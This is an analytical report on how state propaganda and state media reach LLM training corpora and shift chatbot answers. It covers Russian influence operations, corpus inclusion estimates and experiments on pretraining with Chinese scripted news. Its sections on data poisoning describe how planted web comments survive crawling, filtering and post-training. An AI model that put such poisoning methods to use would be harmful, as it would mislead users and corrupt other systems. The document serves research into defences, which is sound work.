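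Most of the files don't carry the agency's logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine. The reporters used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites visible in the leaked screenshots had existed, almost all at the same Russian address. VSquare described another leak that ties the agency to Russia's Presidential Administration.

In a planning document from January 2026, the agency said it had created 200,000 web pages for Germany. It planned to edit 100 articles a month and use them to "train" six AI platforms a month. This is direct evidence that someone at the agency had chatbots in mind, but "train" almost certainly doesn't have its technical meaning here, because outsiders don't control what developers put into a training run. The writer may have meant publishing articles where chatbots would find them, or feeding them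 into conversations with chatbots. The writer may also have chosen the figure of six a month just to make the proposal look good.

If the German pages are copies of Wikipedia, as the agency planned for Armenia, editors working to the target of 100 articles a month would alter at most 1,200 pages in a year, or 0.6 per cent of the site. The rest would be ordinary encyclopedia text, so someone who checked a random sample of pages would probably conclude that the site was reliable.

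The Armenian proposal is dated 14 April, less than two months before the country's election. Under the proposal, editors would track which pages drew the most readers and add their own links and passages to those pages. They also planned to invent crimes by a leading politician, so the project combined slanted content with fabrication.

Bloomberg found three sites with Armenian material copied from Russian-language Wikipedia. On one, a page about the Armenian diaspora appears to copy Wikipedia's text but slant it by leaving out references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The evidence linking the sites to the agency is circumstantial. The agency's proposal called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian role, and one site's host had an office there. A group that works with the agency also credited images to that site. The sites' internet provider suspended them on 9 June.

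The planned think tanks would be harder to classify. The website of one, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", rewrites articles from established journals. One of its articles summarised a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and added the conclusion, which was not in the paper, that Europe faced a political and economic crisis. The article is slanted if readers take that conclusion as the website's own opinion, but false if they take it as the paper's finding, and a fact-checker would have to read the paper to notice the error.

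Russia already has an encyclopedia of this kind, Ruwiki, which doesn't hide its origins. Its editors copied Wikipedia in 2023 and then changed pages on subjects that matter to the Kremlin. They removed material about the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin recruiting prisoners to fight in Ukraine. They also deny the facts of the 2022 massacre of civilians in Bucha by calling it a "provocation".

A copied encyclopedia may have little influence on AI systems. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that such copies rarely last because they lack the editors to keep them up to date. Developers who remove duplicates from training data would probably discard many of the copied pages because they are nearly identical to Wikipedia's. A chatbot searching the web could still retrieve a copied page, especially in a language with few good sources.

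### John Mark Dougan's claims

John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who lives in Moscow, has claimed that his websites had "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence" and that he designed them to "train AI models". Alena Radina, a media researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, quotes both remarks in an article for UTS (2025).

Dougan's stated purpose is clear, but his figure of 35 per cent could refer to models, answers or something else. It is close to the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims in an audit published in March 2025 by NewsGuard, a company that monitors disinformation. Even if Dougan had that audit in mind, its results would not show that a third of a chatbot's knowledge is "infected", because the audit tested only selected false claims.

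Better evidence about Dougan's work appeared in November 2026, when the German newsroom Correctiv published *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* ("Your fight is on the information front") (Bernhard, 2026), which describes data from his computers. According to the data, he was on the team of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that runs a disinformation campaign known as Storm-1516. American and European authorities trace the organisation to Russian military intelligence. The data include messages, emails and a simulation of a program that Dougan developed to spread disinformation articles in bulk using AI. They also show who paid him and how he fell out with his superiors.

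Correctiv checked samples of the data against other records, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the data. Correctiv's source said the data were incomplete. The program is stronger evidence for Dougan's claim that he publishes on a large scale than for his claim that he trains models, since a propagandist could use AI to write articles only for human readers.

Dougan's known output is mostly fabricated. One of his sites, DC Weekly, published an invented story that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, owned a yacht. Correctiv has linked the wider campaign to fake news sites and manipulated videos in Germany's 2025 election. Dougan's case is therefore evidence that a propagandist wants to influence AI models, but not that anyone in his campaign uses accurate content to do it.

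### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is more relevant to accurate content because much of what it publishes is news from other sources. Its sites repost articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, often in machine translation. Radina cites a count of about 182 domains in 74 countries. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a March 2025 study by DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, describes hundreds of sites aimed at more than 80 countries and regions.

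No public contract or leaked plan explains what the Pravda network is for. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the network's audience was machines, partly because its sites publish enormous volumes of text and are awkward for people to use. Any open website that publishes this much would turn up in Common Crawl, so the presence of Pravda pages there does not show that the network was designed to influence AI systems.

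The network's history fits other explanations at least as well. It has spread pro-Kremlin content since 2014, eight years before ChatGPT appeared, so its founders can't have had chatbots in mind. DFRLab found that links to its sites from Wikipedia and X grew rapidly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Reposting also helps sanctioned outlets such as RT reach readers in countries that restrict them. The operators may have begun targeting chatbots later, but the network's high volume and poorly designed sites can't establish that, since both may simply result from low-cost automation.

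It is also unclear how much of the content is false. The network does carry fabrications, such as a February 2025 story that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood actors. DFRLab and CheckFirst examined 153 notes that X users had attached to posts and that cited Pravda sites. About 70 called something "fake" or "fabricated", but people write such notes to correct misleading posts, so that proportion is weak evidence about the network as a whole.

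The researchers also found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, including 922 links on Russian Wikipedia and 580 on Ukrainian Wikipedia. Most of the pages were biographies, accounts of military operations and chronologies of the war. DFRLab suspects a coordinated effort to shape the historical record, but many of the Ukrainian pages documented Russian military losses, which a Kremlin operation would have little reason to promote. At least some of the links probably came from ordinary editors who searched for a source for a name or date and found a Pravda page. If so, those Pravda pages contained usable facts, and editors cited reposted state news because it was convenient.

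A Wikipedia footnote links to an article without adding the article's wording to the encyclopedia. The link may lead readers or search engines to treat the linked site as more credible. It also hides the original source, since someone who would distrust RT may not recognise a Pravda address.

### Do the operators exaggerate?

Radina asks whether concern about "AI grooming" is a moral panic. When she asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot about Russia's motives in Ukraine, both relied on sources such as Reuters and the UN, and no Pravda site appeared. She calls her test anecdotal but cites a more systematic audit in which only 5 per cent of chatbot responses repeated disinformation.

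The operators' own claims of success also deserve suspicion. *Putin's “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for The Insider, describes hacked correspondence between the Social Design Agency and the Presidential Administration. Agency staff compiled a folder of publications for the administration that included both reposts and debunkings of the yacht story. An agency that counts debunkings as evidence of impact can report success whether or not anyone believes the story. Lyndell concludes that the team has had more failures than successes.

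Audience figures can also overstate an operation's reach. The agency claimed 86 million views for a false story about Zelensky buying his mother apartments in Dubai. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* also links the story to the agency. By the agency's own count, 10 million of those views came from 19 "project contractors". Contractors also supplied 2 million of the 10.6 million views of a false story about the Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, who won the election decisively.

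Parscale's team told Axios that popular chatbots were using information from its sites, but the team declined to release data. Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using language from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner also failed to get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network. Israeli officials seem unimpressed with Parscale's wider campaign, according to ynet's *Israel hired Trump's former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026), which quotes the complaint that "things have only gotten worse". That complaint is about public opinion, and a campaign that fails to change public opinion could still affect some chatbot answers.

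Hanover has done better. The Jerusalem Post reports that ChatGPT cited it in response to neutral questions from Politico. The Post also asked several chatbots whether the Israeli army was the most moral army. Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover, while Claude and Gemini did not cite it and Grok used no sources. These few queries show that a chatbot can draw on a website only weeks old, but not how often ordinary users see the site. The Post's question was also almost identical to one of Hanover's headlines, which made a match more likely.

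The sceptics are right that operators overstate their results, but this is weaker evidence about their intentions. Even when an agency inflates the numbers it reports to the Kremlin, the Kremlin still wants those results to be real. The low figures for how often chatbots repeat disinformation also come from tests of false claims, which would not catch a chatbot repeating Culturavia's sentence about Israel's growing Christian population.

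## How much state media ends up in training data

Sponsors can pay for websites aimed at chatbots, and states publish far more news with no thought of AI. Either kind of text changes what a model learns in training only if it reaches a training corpus. Researchers have estimated how much of this text reaches corpora by counting pages from known outlets, searching corpora for official wording, and checking whether finished models can recite that wording. They mostly didn't separate true text from false, so their figures include both accurate reports and fabrications.

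### How a page gets through

Suppose the Russian state agency TASS publishes an English report on traffic across the Kerch Strait Bridge. Each month, Common Crawl draws a list of addresses for its crawler from a much larger database. If the report's address is on the list and the site doesn't block the crawler, the crawler saves the page's code. Extraction software is then designed to keep the article and remove menus, adverts and other clutter.

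Developers then filter the pages. Simple rules remove pages that are too short, repeat themselves, contain too many symbols or come from a blocked address. A language detector removes text in unwanted languages. What is left is scored by a quality classifier, a small program trained to recognise text that resembles, for example, Wikipedia or educational material. Developers also remove duplicates.

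The TASS report is free, fluent and about the right length, so it should do well at every step. None of the steps tests whether it is true or balanced. Accuracy helps only indirectly. The quality filter is more likely to reject a fabricated story on a badly machine-translated site than agency copy, but a well-written fabrication would pass as easily as the agency copy. A blocklist could stop the report if the developer had put TASS on it. FineWeb, an openly released English corpus made from Common Crawl, evidently includes Russian state outlets, since Li and colleagues found 8.26 million of their pages in it.

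Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put numbers on these steps. They studied comments that outsiders leave on other people's web pages, and estimated how likely such a comment is to end up in a corpus. Their formula multiplies three probabilities:

> P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that a page taken at random from the crawl lets outsiders add text. P(captured) is the chance that the added text is still there after crawling and extraction, and P(not filtered) is the chance that it then survives the filters. The researchers found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from a recent crawl. They simulated the later steps on saved copies of pages, using the tools behind an open corpus called Dolma 3. The result was

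> 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 per cent.

An attempt to plant a comment on a random page would have roughly a 1 in 750 chance of reaching the corpus. That 0.13 per cent is the chance of success per attempt, not the share of planted text in any real corpus. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of documents would be about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but that comparison assumes someone tried every page in the crawl. Each affected document would also contain only a short planted comment, about 37 words on average in the simulation. The test comments favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, so the estimate doesn't cover state news or political falsehoods.

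The study's calculation is still useful for thinking about state media. A government with its own news site doesn't need anyone else's page, so its first factor is 1 instead of 0.034, which by itself makes inclusion 29 times as likely. Its second factor should be higher too, since extraction software is designed to keep the main article. The third factor, 5.5 per cent, combines three filters that pass 28.8, 40.4 and 47.1 per cent of the pages that reach them. The second filter is meant to remove text that isn't English, so for English articles the more relevant figure is the roughly 14 per cent that the other two pass together. News agency copy probably does better than that, because the test used a mixture of ordinary web pages with comment sections, but the study didn't measure news separately. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

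Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, nonsense strings and repeated instructions disappeared, but about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived. Rewriting might soften the loaded wording in a state news report, but it wouldn't restore a fact the report left out.

### Counting pages by publisher

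Li and colleagues built WorldStateMedia, a collection of state media articles, by searching FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, for the web addresses of state outlets. The collection contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Both corpora contain only text that has already passed the filters, so a developer who used them would train on these articles.

The count of 118 million includes repeats. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because its developers found that removing those too made the trained models worse. Most state media articles change little after publication, so the crawler keeps saving the same ones. Counting each web address only once reduces the total to 58 million. Nearly all of the drop is in English, from 79 million to 21 million, so a model trained on all of FineWeb would be trained on the average English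 state media article almost four times.

Even with the repeats, state media make up only 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of the pages in each English crawl. State-controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives these outlets' share of the whole crawl, which is still no more than 0.6 per cent, as the last two rows of the table show.

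| Share of English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets, as a share of state media | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets, as a share of all pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets, as a share of all pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

State-controlled outlets' share of the web is only slightly larger than it was in 2013 and about half what it was in early 2017. The share of independent state media, most of it from countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada and Ireland, has fallen almost to zero.

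Li and colleagues trace the change to two shifts. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. More recently the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less, which they attribute to publishers blocking crawlers. They date this second shift to late 2024, but their figures show the controlled share rising from about 70 to 81 per cent around the start of 2024 and from 85 to 91 per cent in early 2025.

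The explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from page counts, since the researchers don't report checking which sites blocked the crawler. Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets have escaped the financial pressures on the press in democracies, which may be why they often leave their articles free. Meanwhile, publishers such as the New York Times are suing to stop AI companies from using their work without payment. A newspaper that blocks crawlers protects its articles but raises the proportion of government-directed news in what crawlers can still collect. A large developer can make up some of the loss by licensing newspaper archives, which a small one may not be able to afford.

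The labels exaggerate the trend somewhat, because the 2025 classification treats even older articles from the US Agency for Global Media, Voice of America's parent, as controlled. It counts 58 per cent of the 15.7 million American pages in English as controlled, whereas under the agency's earlier label every American page in the collection would count as independent. At about 9.2 million pages, more than Russia's total, the United States is the largest "controlled" supplier of English text, mostly through articles that its broadcasters published while they still counted as independent.

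Under the 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33 to 82 per cent instead of from 39 to 93. So the trend is real, but the 93 per cent is not the share that comes from outlets like RT.

### Languages with few other sources

State media makes up a far larger share of training data in some languages than in English. The table gives examples from FineWeb-2, and its last column shows how much of the state media text comes from controlled outlets.

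| Language | All pages in the corpus | State media's share | Controlled part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
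| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

State media accounts for about 30,000 pages in Uyghur and more than a million in Chinese. But it makes up a much larger share of the Uyghur training data, because little other Uyghur text is available, while there are hundreds of millions of other Chinese pages.

A language can have a high share of state media text without that text being the home government's propaganda. All the state media text in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, comes from independent outlets. Hausa is spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger, but Nigerian state media supplied only 323 pages in all languages other than English, so nearly all of the roughly 40,000 Hausa pages must come from elsewhere, presumably from foreign broadcasters. The Uyghur pages are harder to attribute. About 40 per cent come from outlets without a label, and the published figures don't show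 which governments are behind the rest. China publishes in Uyghur, but Radio Free Asia has also done so, and it too counts as controlled because it belongs to the US Agency for Global Media.

The count also misses most state media that exist mainly on radio and television, as in India, and may miss outlets that have changed their web address. The denominator includes shops, forums and recipe sites. Li and colleagues suggest that state media's share of news pages would be a better measure, but they don't calculate it.

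### Counting by wording

Searching by publishers' web addresses misses government text that appears on other sites, so Waight and colleagues searched for the wording itself. They compared the 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open corpus derived from Common Crawl, with the scripted newspaper articles and the articles from the Xuexi Qiangguo app.

The researchers' software split each document into overlapping five-word sequences and scored every pair of documents from 0 (no sequences in common) to 1 (identical). They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two research assistants then read a sample of pairs. Even among the weakest matches, with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw signs of copying in 86 per cent and the other in 95 per cent.

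About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched. That share is roughly eight times the 0.2 per cent of Chinese pages that Li and colleagues found by web address, though the two studies used different corpora and different lists of sources. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from a known Chinese government or news site. The site with the most matches, owned by the Communist Party's Beijing committee, supplied just 4,059. The top ten also included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* calls this spread through reposts and ordinary web pages "recirculation".

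A match doesn't show that a government wrote the page. Most matched documents share only some passages with an official text, and many are jumbles of unrelated items saved from one web page. Chinese officials and companies also use standard political phrases without anyone sending them a script. A foreign newspaper that quoted a party statement at length to criticise it could match too. The 1.64 per cent therefore measures how far official wording has spread, not how many of the pages are slanted.

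In another respect the figure is too low, because it covers only two kinds of state-coordinated text. The researchers found higher match rates when they compared a sample of CulturaX with articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of China's main television news.

Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2026) reports that state-scripted news was 41 times as common in the corpus as Chinese-language Wikipedia entries. That comparison includes official wording found on any site, but only Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's wording on any site too, the ratio fell to about 12.

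### The share within a topic

The share of state-coordinated text varies by subject, so the overall figure is a poor guide to any particular one. Among Chinese documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3.28 and 23.98 per cent matched state-coordinated text, depending on the keyword. Documents that mention football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

In a hypothetical corpus of a million documents, 1,000 concern a disputed island, and 240 of those repeat one government's wording. Those 240 make up 0.024 per cent of the corpus but 24 per cent of the documents about the island. The model learns which words tend to follow the island's name mainly from those 1,000 documents, and documents on other subjects do little to dilute their effect. A developer who looked only at the share of the whole corpus would therefore underestimate the influence of the government's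 text.

One weakness of the keyword figures is that they count a company page as a document about Xi Jinping even if it names him only to repeat a slogan. A model would learn little about his record from such a page, but it could learn which phrases usually surround his name.

No comparable figure exists for Crimea. Li and colleagues compared Russian outlets with Ukrainian ones but did not calculate what share of all English text about the peninsula comes from either. That share would be more useful than the 0.2 per cent figure for understanding a chatbot's answers about Crimea.

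### What models can recite

The companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it. But models sometimes memorise text that appears many times in training, and researchers can test for that.

Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished the state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text. They gave a model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted the phrase as memorised if fewer than about 40 per cent of the characters would have to change for the two to match. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorised between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, excluding those they refused to complete.

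The researchers deliberately chose phrases that were common and distinctive, so the result does not mean that the models had memorised up to a tenth of Chinese state media. A better comparison is with phrases typical of the rest of the Chinese web, including standard notices such as the one saying that an article represents only its author's views. The models completed those phrases no more often, so they seem to have memorised the Party's stock phrases at least as well as the web's standard disclaimers.

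A formula about Xi Jinping Thought appears in so many places that a model could learn it without training on any state news, so the researchers also tested longer passages. They took three consecutive sentences from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, and gave the models the first half of each passage. Together, the five models reproduced 37 different passages closely enough to count as matches.

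Some of these passages are dry and easy to check, such as a report that the central bank cut the one-year lending rate by 0.25 percentage points to 5.1 per cent and a description of a cargo spacecraft launch. Others carry a political message, such as Xi's declaration that China had solved the problem of absolute poverty. Waight and colleagues didn't fact-check the passages, but the list suggests that commercial models have learned from routine, accurate state news as well as from slogans.

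Thirty-seven is a small number, but it is enough to show that some of this text was in the training data. We can infer little from a low rate about how much more there was, since models can reproduce only a small part of the text they were trained on. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1 per cent for one older model.

Messing, a co-author of the paper, later repeated the phrase test with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. These models completed both state-coordinated phrases and general web phrases at much higher rates, so the increase isn't specific to state media. Larger models tend to memorise more of everything. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the researchers also gave the newer models different instructions and allowed them longer outputs, which may explain part of the increase.

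### Influence operations in the archive

In its April 2026 audit, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for specific influence operations and then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, could recite their articles. The model was trained on text up to December 2023. DFRLab gave it the opening sentence of an article and looked at how it continued.

The Pravda network's English-language site had 37 pages in Common Crawl's archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a directory of its pages that crawlers can follow, but DFRLab thinks the number rose because Common Crawl's software had begun to rate the site as more valuable. Most of the pages appeared after the model's cut-off date, so the recitation test can't show whether any model has learned from them.

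DFRLab also looked at Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that, according to Google, distribute state media under other names. Many of their sites are in the archive, but the pages DFRLab checked contained no article text. The sites load the text with scripts, which did more to keep it out of training data than any filter. In Graf and colleagues' formula, P(captured) is close to zero for this material, as it was for the online adverts they tested.

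Press releases on the same sites load without scripts, and the archive holds their full text. Llama reproduced one of them almost word for word. It came from CGTN, the Chinese state's international broadcaster, and promoted CGTN's documentary for the 20th anniversary of the Iraq War around the time of President Biden's second Summit for Democracy. DFRLab doesn't dispute any facts in the release, and a reminder of the Iraq War during an American summit on democracy can make its point without saying anything false. The release also went out through PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so the model may have learned it from another site.

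In another test, the model continued an RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, again almost word for word. The crawler had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. The article's claim was false, but the repetition that made it easy to memorise is just as common in accurate state news, as the fourfold copies in FineWeb show.

In 2023, Common Crawl also saved nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of them. A recitation test can't show whether Meta's filters removed the pages before training or Llama was trained on them without memorising them.

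DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That seems too confident. Forty thousand pages could matter on a subject that hardly anyone else covers, but most subjects are also covered by many other pages, including some from the Russian state itself. FineWeb has 8.26 million pages from official Russian outlets, and around 2 million would remain if three quarters were repeats, as in the English collection generally. Those pages have already passed a developer's filters, while the Pravda pages were counted before any filtering.

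## What training on slanted text does to a model

A page in a training corpus may not change what a chatbot says. The model may learn the page's phrasing but never use it in an answer, and post-training may hide what the model learned. Researchers have tested whether texts change a model's answers by training models on chosen texts and comparing their answers. Most of these studies used false claims or opinions. One team used real state news but didn't check whether it was true.

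### What predicting the next word teaches

During pretraining, the software scores each prediction by the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the higher the probability, the smaller the loss.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences that begin "In 2014 Crimea", of which 80 continue with "rejoined" and 20 with "was" (as in "was annexed"). If the model gives "rejoined" a probability of q and "was" the rest, its average loss on that word is

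> L(q) = −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.8, the share of sentences that use "rejoined", so training pushes the model towards the proportions in its data. The loss depends only on how often a sentence appears in that data, regardless of whether it is true or fair.

Omissions have a similar effect. If 95 of 100 reports on the referendum go straight from the result to the celebrations, the model learns that mentions of celebrations usually follow the result and mentions of soldiers rarely do, even if every statement in the reports is true.

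A model's answers can also be more one-sided than its training data. Chatbots tend to favour likely words, and one that always chose the most likely word would write "rejoined" every time, even though a fifth of the sentences used different wording.

However, a model predicts from much more context than three words. It could learn that "rejoined" tends to appear in TASS reports and "annexed" in Reuters ones, and use whichever suits the kind of text it is writing. Training on state media would then teach the model to imitate state media, and its answers to ordinary users might hardly change. Experiments are needed to measure how far the wording spreads beyond its source.

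### A model trained on Chinese state news

In the most relevant experiment, Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Its original training data included very little Chinese text, and so probably almost no Chinese state-coordinated media.

The researchers continued the pretraining of three separate copies, each on a different kind of Chinese text:

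- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- articles from state-controlled newspapers that had no government script
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, after removing any that overlapped noticeably with official text.

The researchers saved each copy ten times, once every 6,400 training examples. They then trained every saved version, and the original model, on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, mostly in English, so that it could respond to questions. They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o, as an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' answers), compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China.

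After extra training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model won almost 80 per cent of the comparisons. It would have won about half if the training had made no difference. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect.

Each example is a passage of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so 6,400 examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount by pretraining standards. They probably come from fewer than 6,400 articles. Each collection had only 41,517 articles but supplied 64,000 examples by the end, so some articles must have supplied more than one.

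The table summarises two sets of answers, translated from Chinese, that the researchers chose as illustrations. The retrained versions had each seen 64,000 examples.

| Extra training | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | "To a certain extent" |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party | Yes, under a "multi-party system" |
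| Unscripted state news | No, it is a socialist state with a "hybrid" system | Yes, but with problems, such as candidates needing government approval |
| Scripted state news | No, it is a democratic country | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

When asked about elections, the model trained on scripted news left out the need for government approval, much as the referendum reply left out the soldiers. When asked about autocracy, it went beyond omission and claimed that China is a democracy, which most political scientists outside China would reject. The experiment therefore measures favourability in general, and a more favourable answer may be slanted, false or both, or even fairer than the original.

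The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much. When GPT-4o rated each answer separately on whether it reflected positively on its subject, scripted news again produced the largest increase. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more positive about governments in general.

The effect spread to questions about China in other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. In that order, these three languages share fewer and fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training articles. The effect was smaller in English, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese.

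Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a later and smaller model, and reached the same conclusions. The result also held when they reduced the number of weights that the extra training could adjust.

The researchers trained the models on the Chinese text last, which probably exaggerates the effect because later training tends to overwrite earlier training. A developer who mixed the same articles into a large corpus would probably see a smaller change. The researchers acknowledge this and present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, because they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

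### Scripted and unscripted news

Scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news, although both come from state-controlled newspapers. This result is harder to dismiss as obvious than a model becoming more favourable to China's government after training on text that praises it. The researchers paired each scripted article with an unscripted one on a similar topic, from the same year and of similar length, and trained both models on their articles in the same order of topics, years and lengths. The amount of Chinese state news in the training data therefore can't be the whole explanation.

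This is the closest existing test of the effect of slant separate from that of subject, but the articles were only loosely matched by topic. The researchers merged 110 topics into broad groups, such as business and finance or local politics, so a scripted report praising an anti-corruption campaign could have been paired with an unscripted one about a city's new bus routes. They also dropped 6,034 scripted articles (12.7 per cent) that they couldn't match, and these may have covered the subjects on which the state gives newspapers the least freedom. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the matching doesn't remove all differences in topic.

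Uniform phrasing could also explain some of the gap. The researchers removed duplicates, but articles written to government scripts still share stock phrases. The researchers suggest that an institution will have the most influence when it expresses its key ideas in consistent wording, because a model learns such wording easily. If so, a government could affect a model more by repeating mildly slanted sentences than by publishing more extreme ones in varied language.

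Scripted articles might also contain more false claims than unscripted ones, or fewer, since officials are presumably careful with names and figures. The experiment shows that something about scripted news besides its source and broad subject affects the model. That could be selection, wording, repetition, falsehood or a mixture.

### How much survives post-training

Waight and colleagues also translated their 6,706 instructions and answers into Chinese and repeated the post-training. The scripted articles then had a smaller effect on answers to Chinese questions. The instructions had the same content, so the language of post-training seems to matter. A developer that does most of its post-training in English may leave more of the slant in the model's answers in other languages.

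Graf and colleagues examined post-training more closely, using comments that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and mixed the comments with ordinary web text throughout training. Planted text in a real corpus would be spread out more like this than added all at the end. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring one side, put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

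Models trained without the comments preferred the favoured company a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the comments added when they made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens.

| Model size | Before post-training | After post-training | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
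| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The raw models shifted by about the same amount whatever their size, but post-training removed more of the shift from the larger ones. The figures in the last two rows are approximate, because each score is based on 60 test questions and 2.6 points is fewer than two questions.

The share of the shift that remains after post-training also depends on how much of the training data the comments make up. When they made up only 0.001 per cent of the tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 11.2 points before post-training and 2.3 after, so about a fifth of the shift remained. The final shift was almost the same as when the comments made up a hundred times as much of the data.

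The comments in the table looked like chat transcripts, so they differed from news articles in form as well as content. The researchers also tried questions and answers without labels, which are closer to ordinary prose. These shifted the raw 1.3-billion-parameter model almost as much (18.2 points), but the shift disappeared after post-training. This suggests that text resembling a chatbot's own answers has a more lasting effect. If so, the result is somewhat reassuring about state news, but less so about question-and-answer websites like Hanover's.

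The trend suggests that post-training would remove the slant from a commercial chatbot, but the largest of these models is very small by commercial standards, and Waight and colleagues' much larger model still gave clearly more favourable answers after post-training. They added the slanted text at the end of training, just before post-training, and kept the post-training brief, and either choice could explain the difference. The two studies also measured different things, so a model might stop preferring Boeing when asked to compare it with Airbus but still describe Boeing in warmer language.

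The comments are a poor stand-in for accurate news. One makes the unsupported factual claim that pilots prefer flying Boeing planes, and none gives a true but selective account of the two companies.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) offers some evidence that post-training changes what a model writes more than what it has learned. Using 12 prompts, the researchers altered a model's internal activity in directions associated with political topics. Before post-training, the model's text on politically charged prompts shifted to match the direction. After post-training, the model wrote balanced text whichever direction they used, although one change of direction subtly shifted the framing.

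The paper also reports that partisan scores for the models' internal activity moved identically before and after post-training. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores depend only on the directions the researchers chose, not on what the model generates. The change in framing is more relevant to accurate content because it shows that text can look non-partisan and still vary in emphasis, which a test that looks only for openly partisan statements would miss.

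### Do models share the stances of their training data?

Researchers can also compare existing models with their training corpora. Li and colleagues cite 2023 research which found that models reflect political biases in their training text and carry them into tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, with their training data on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment.

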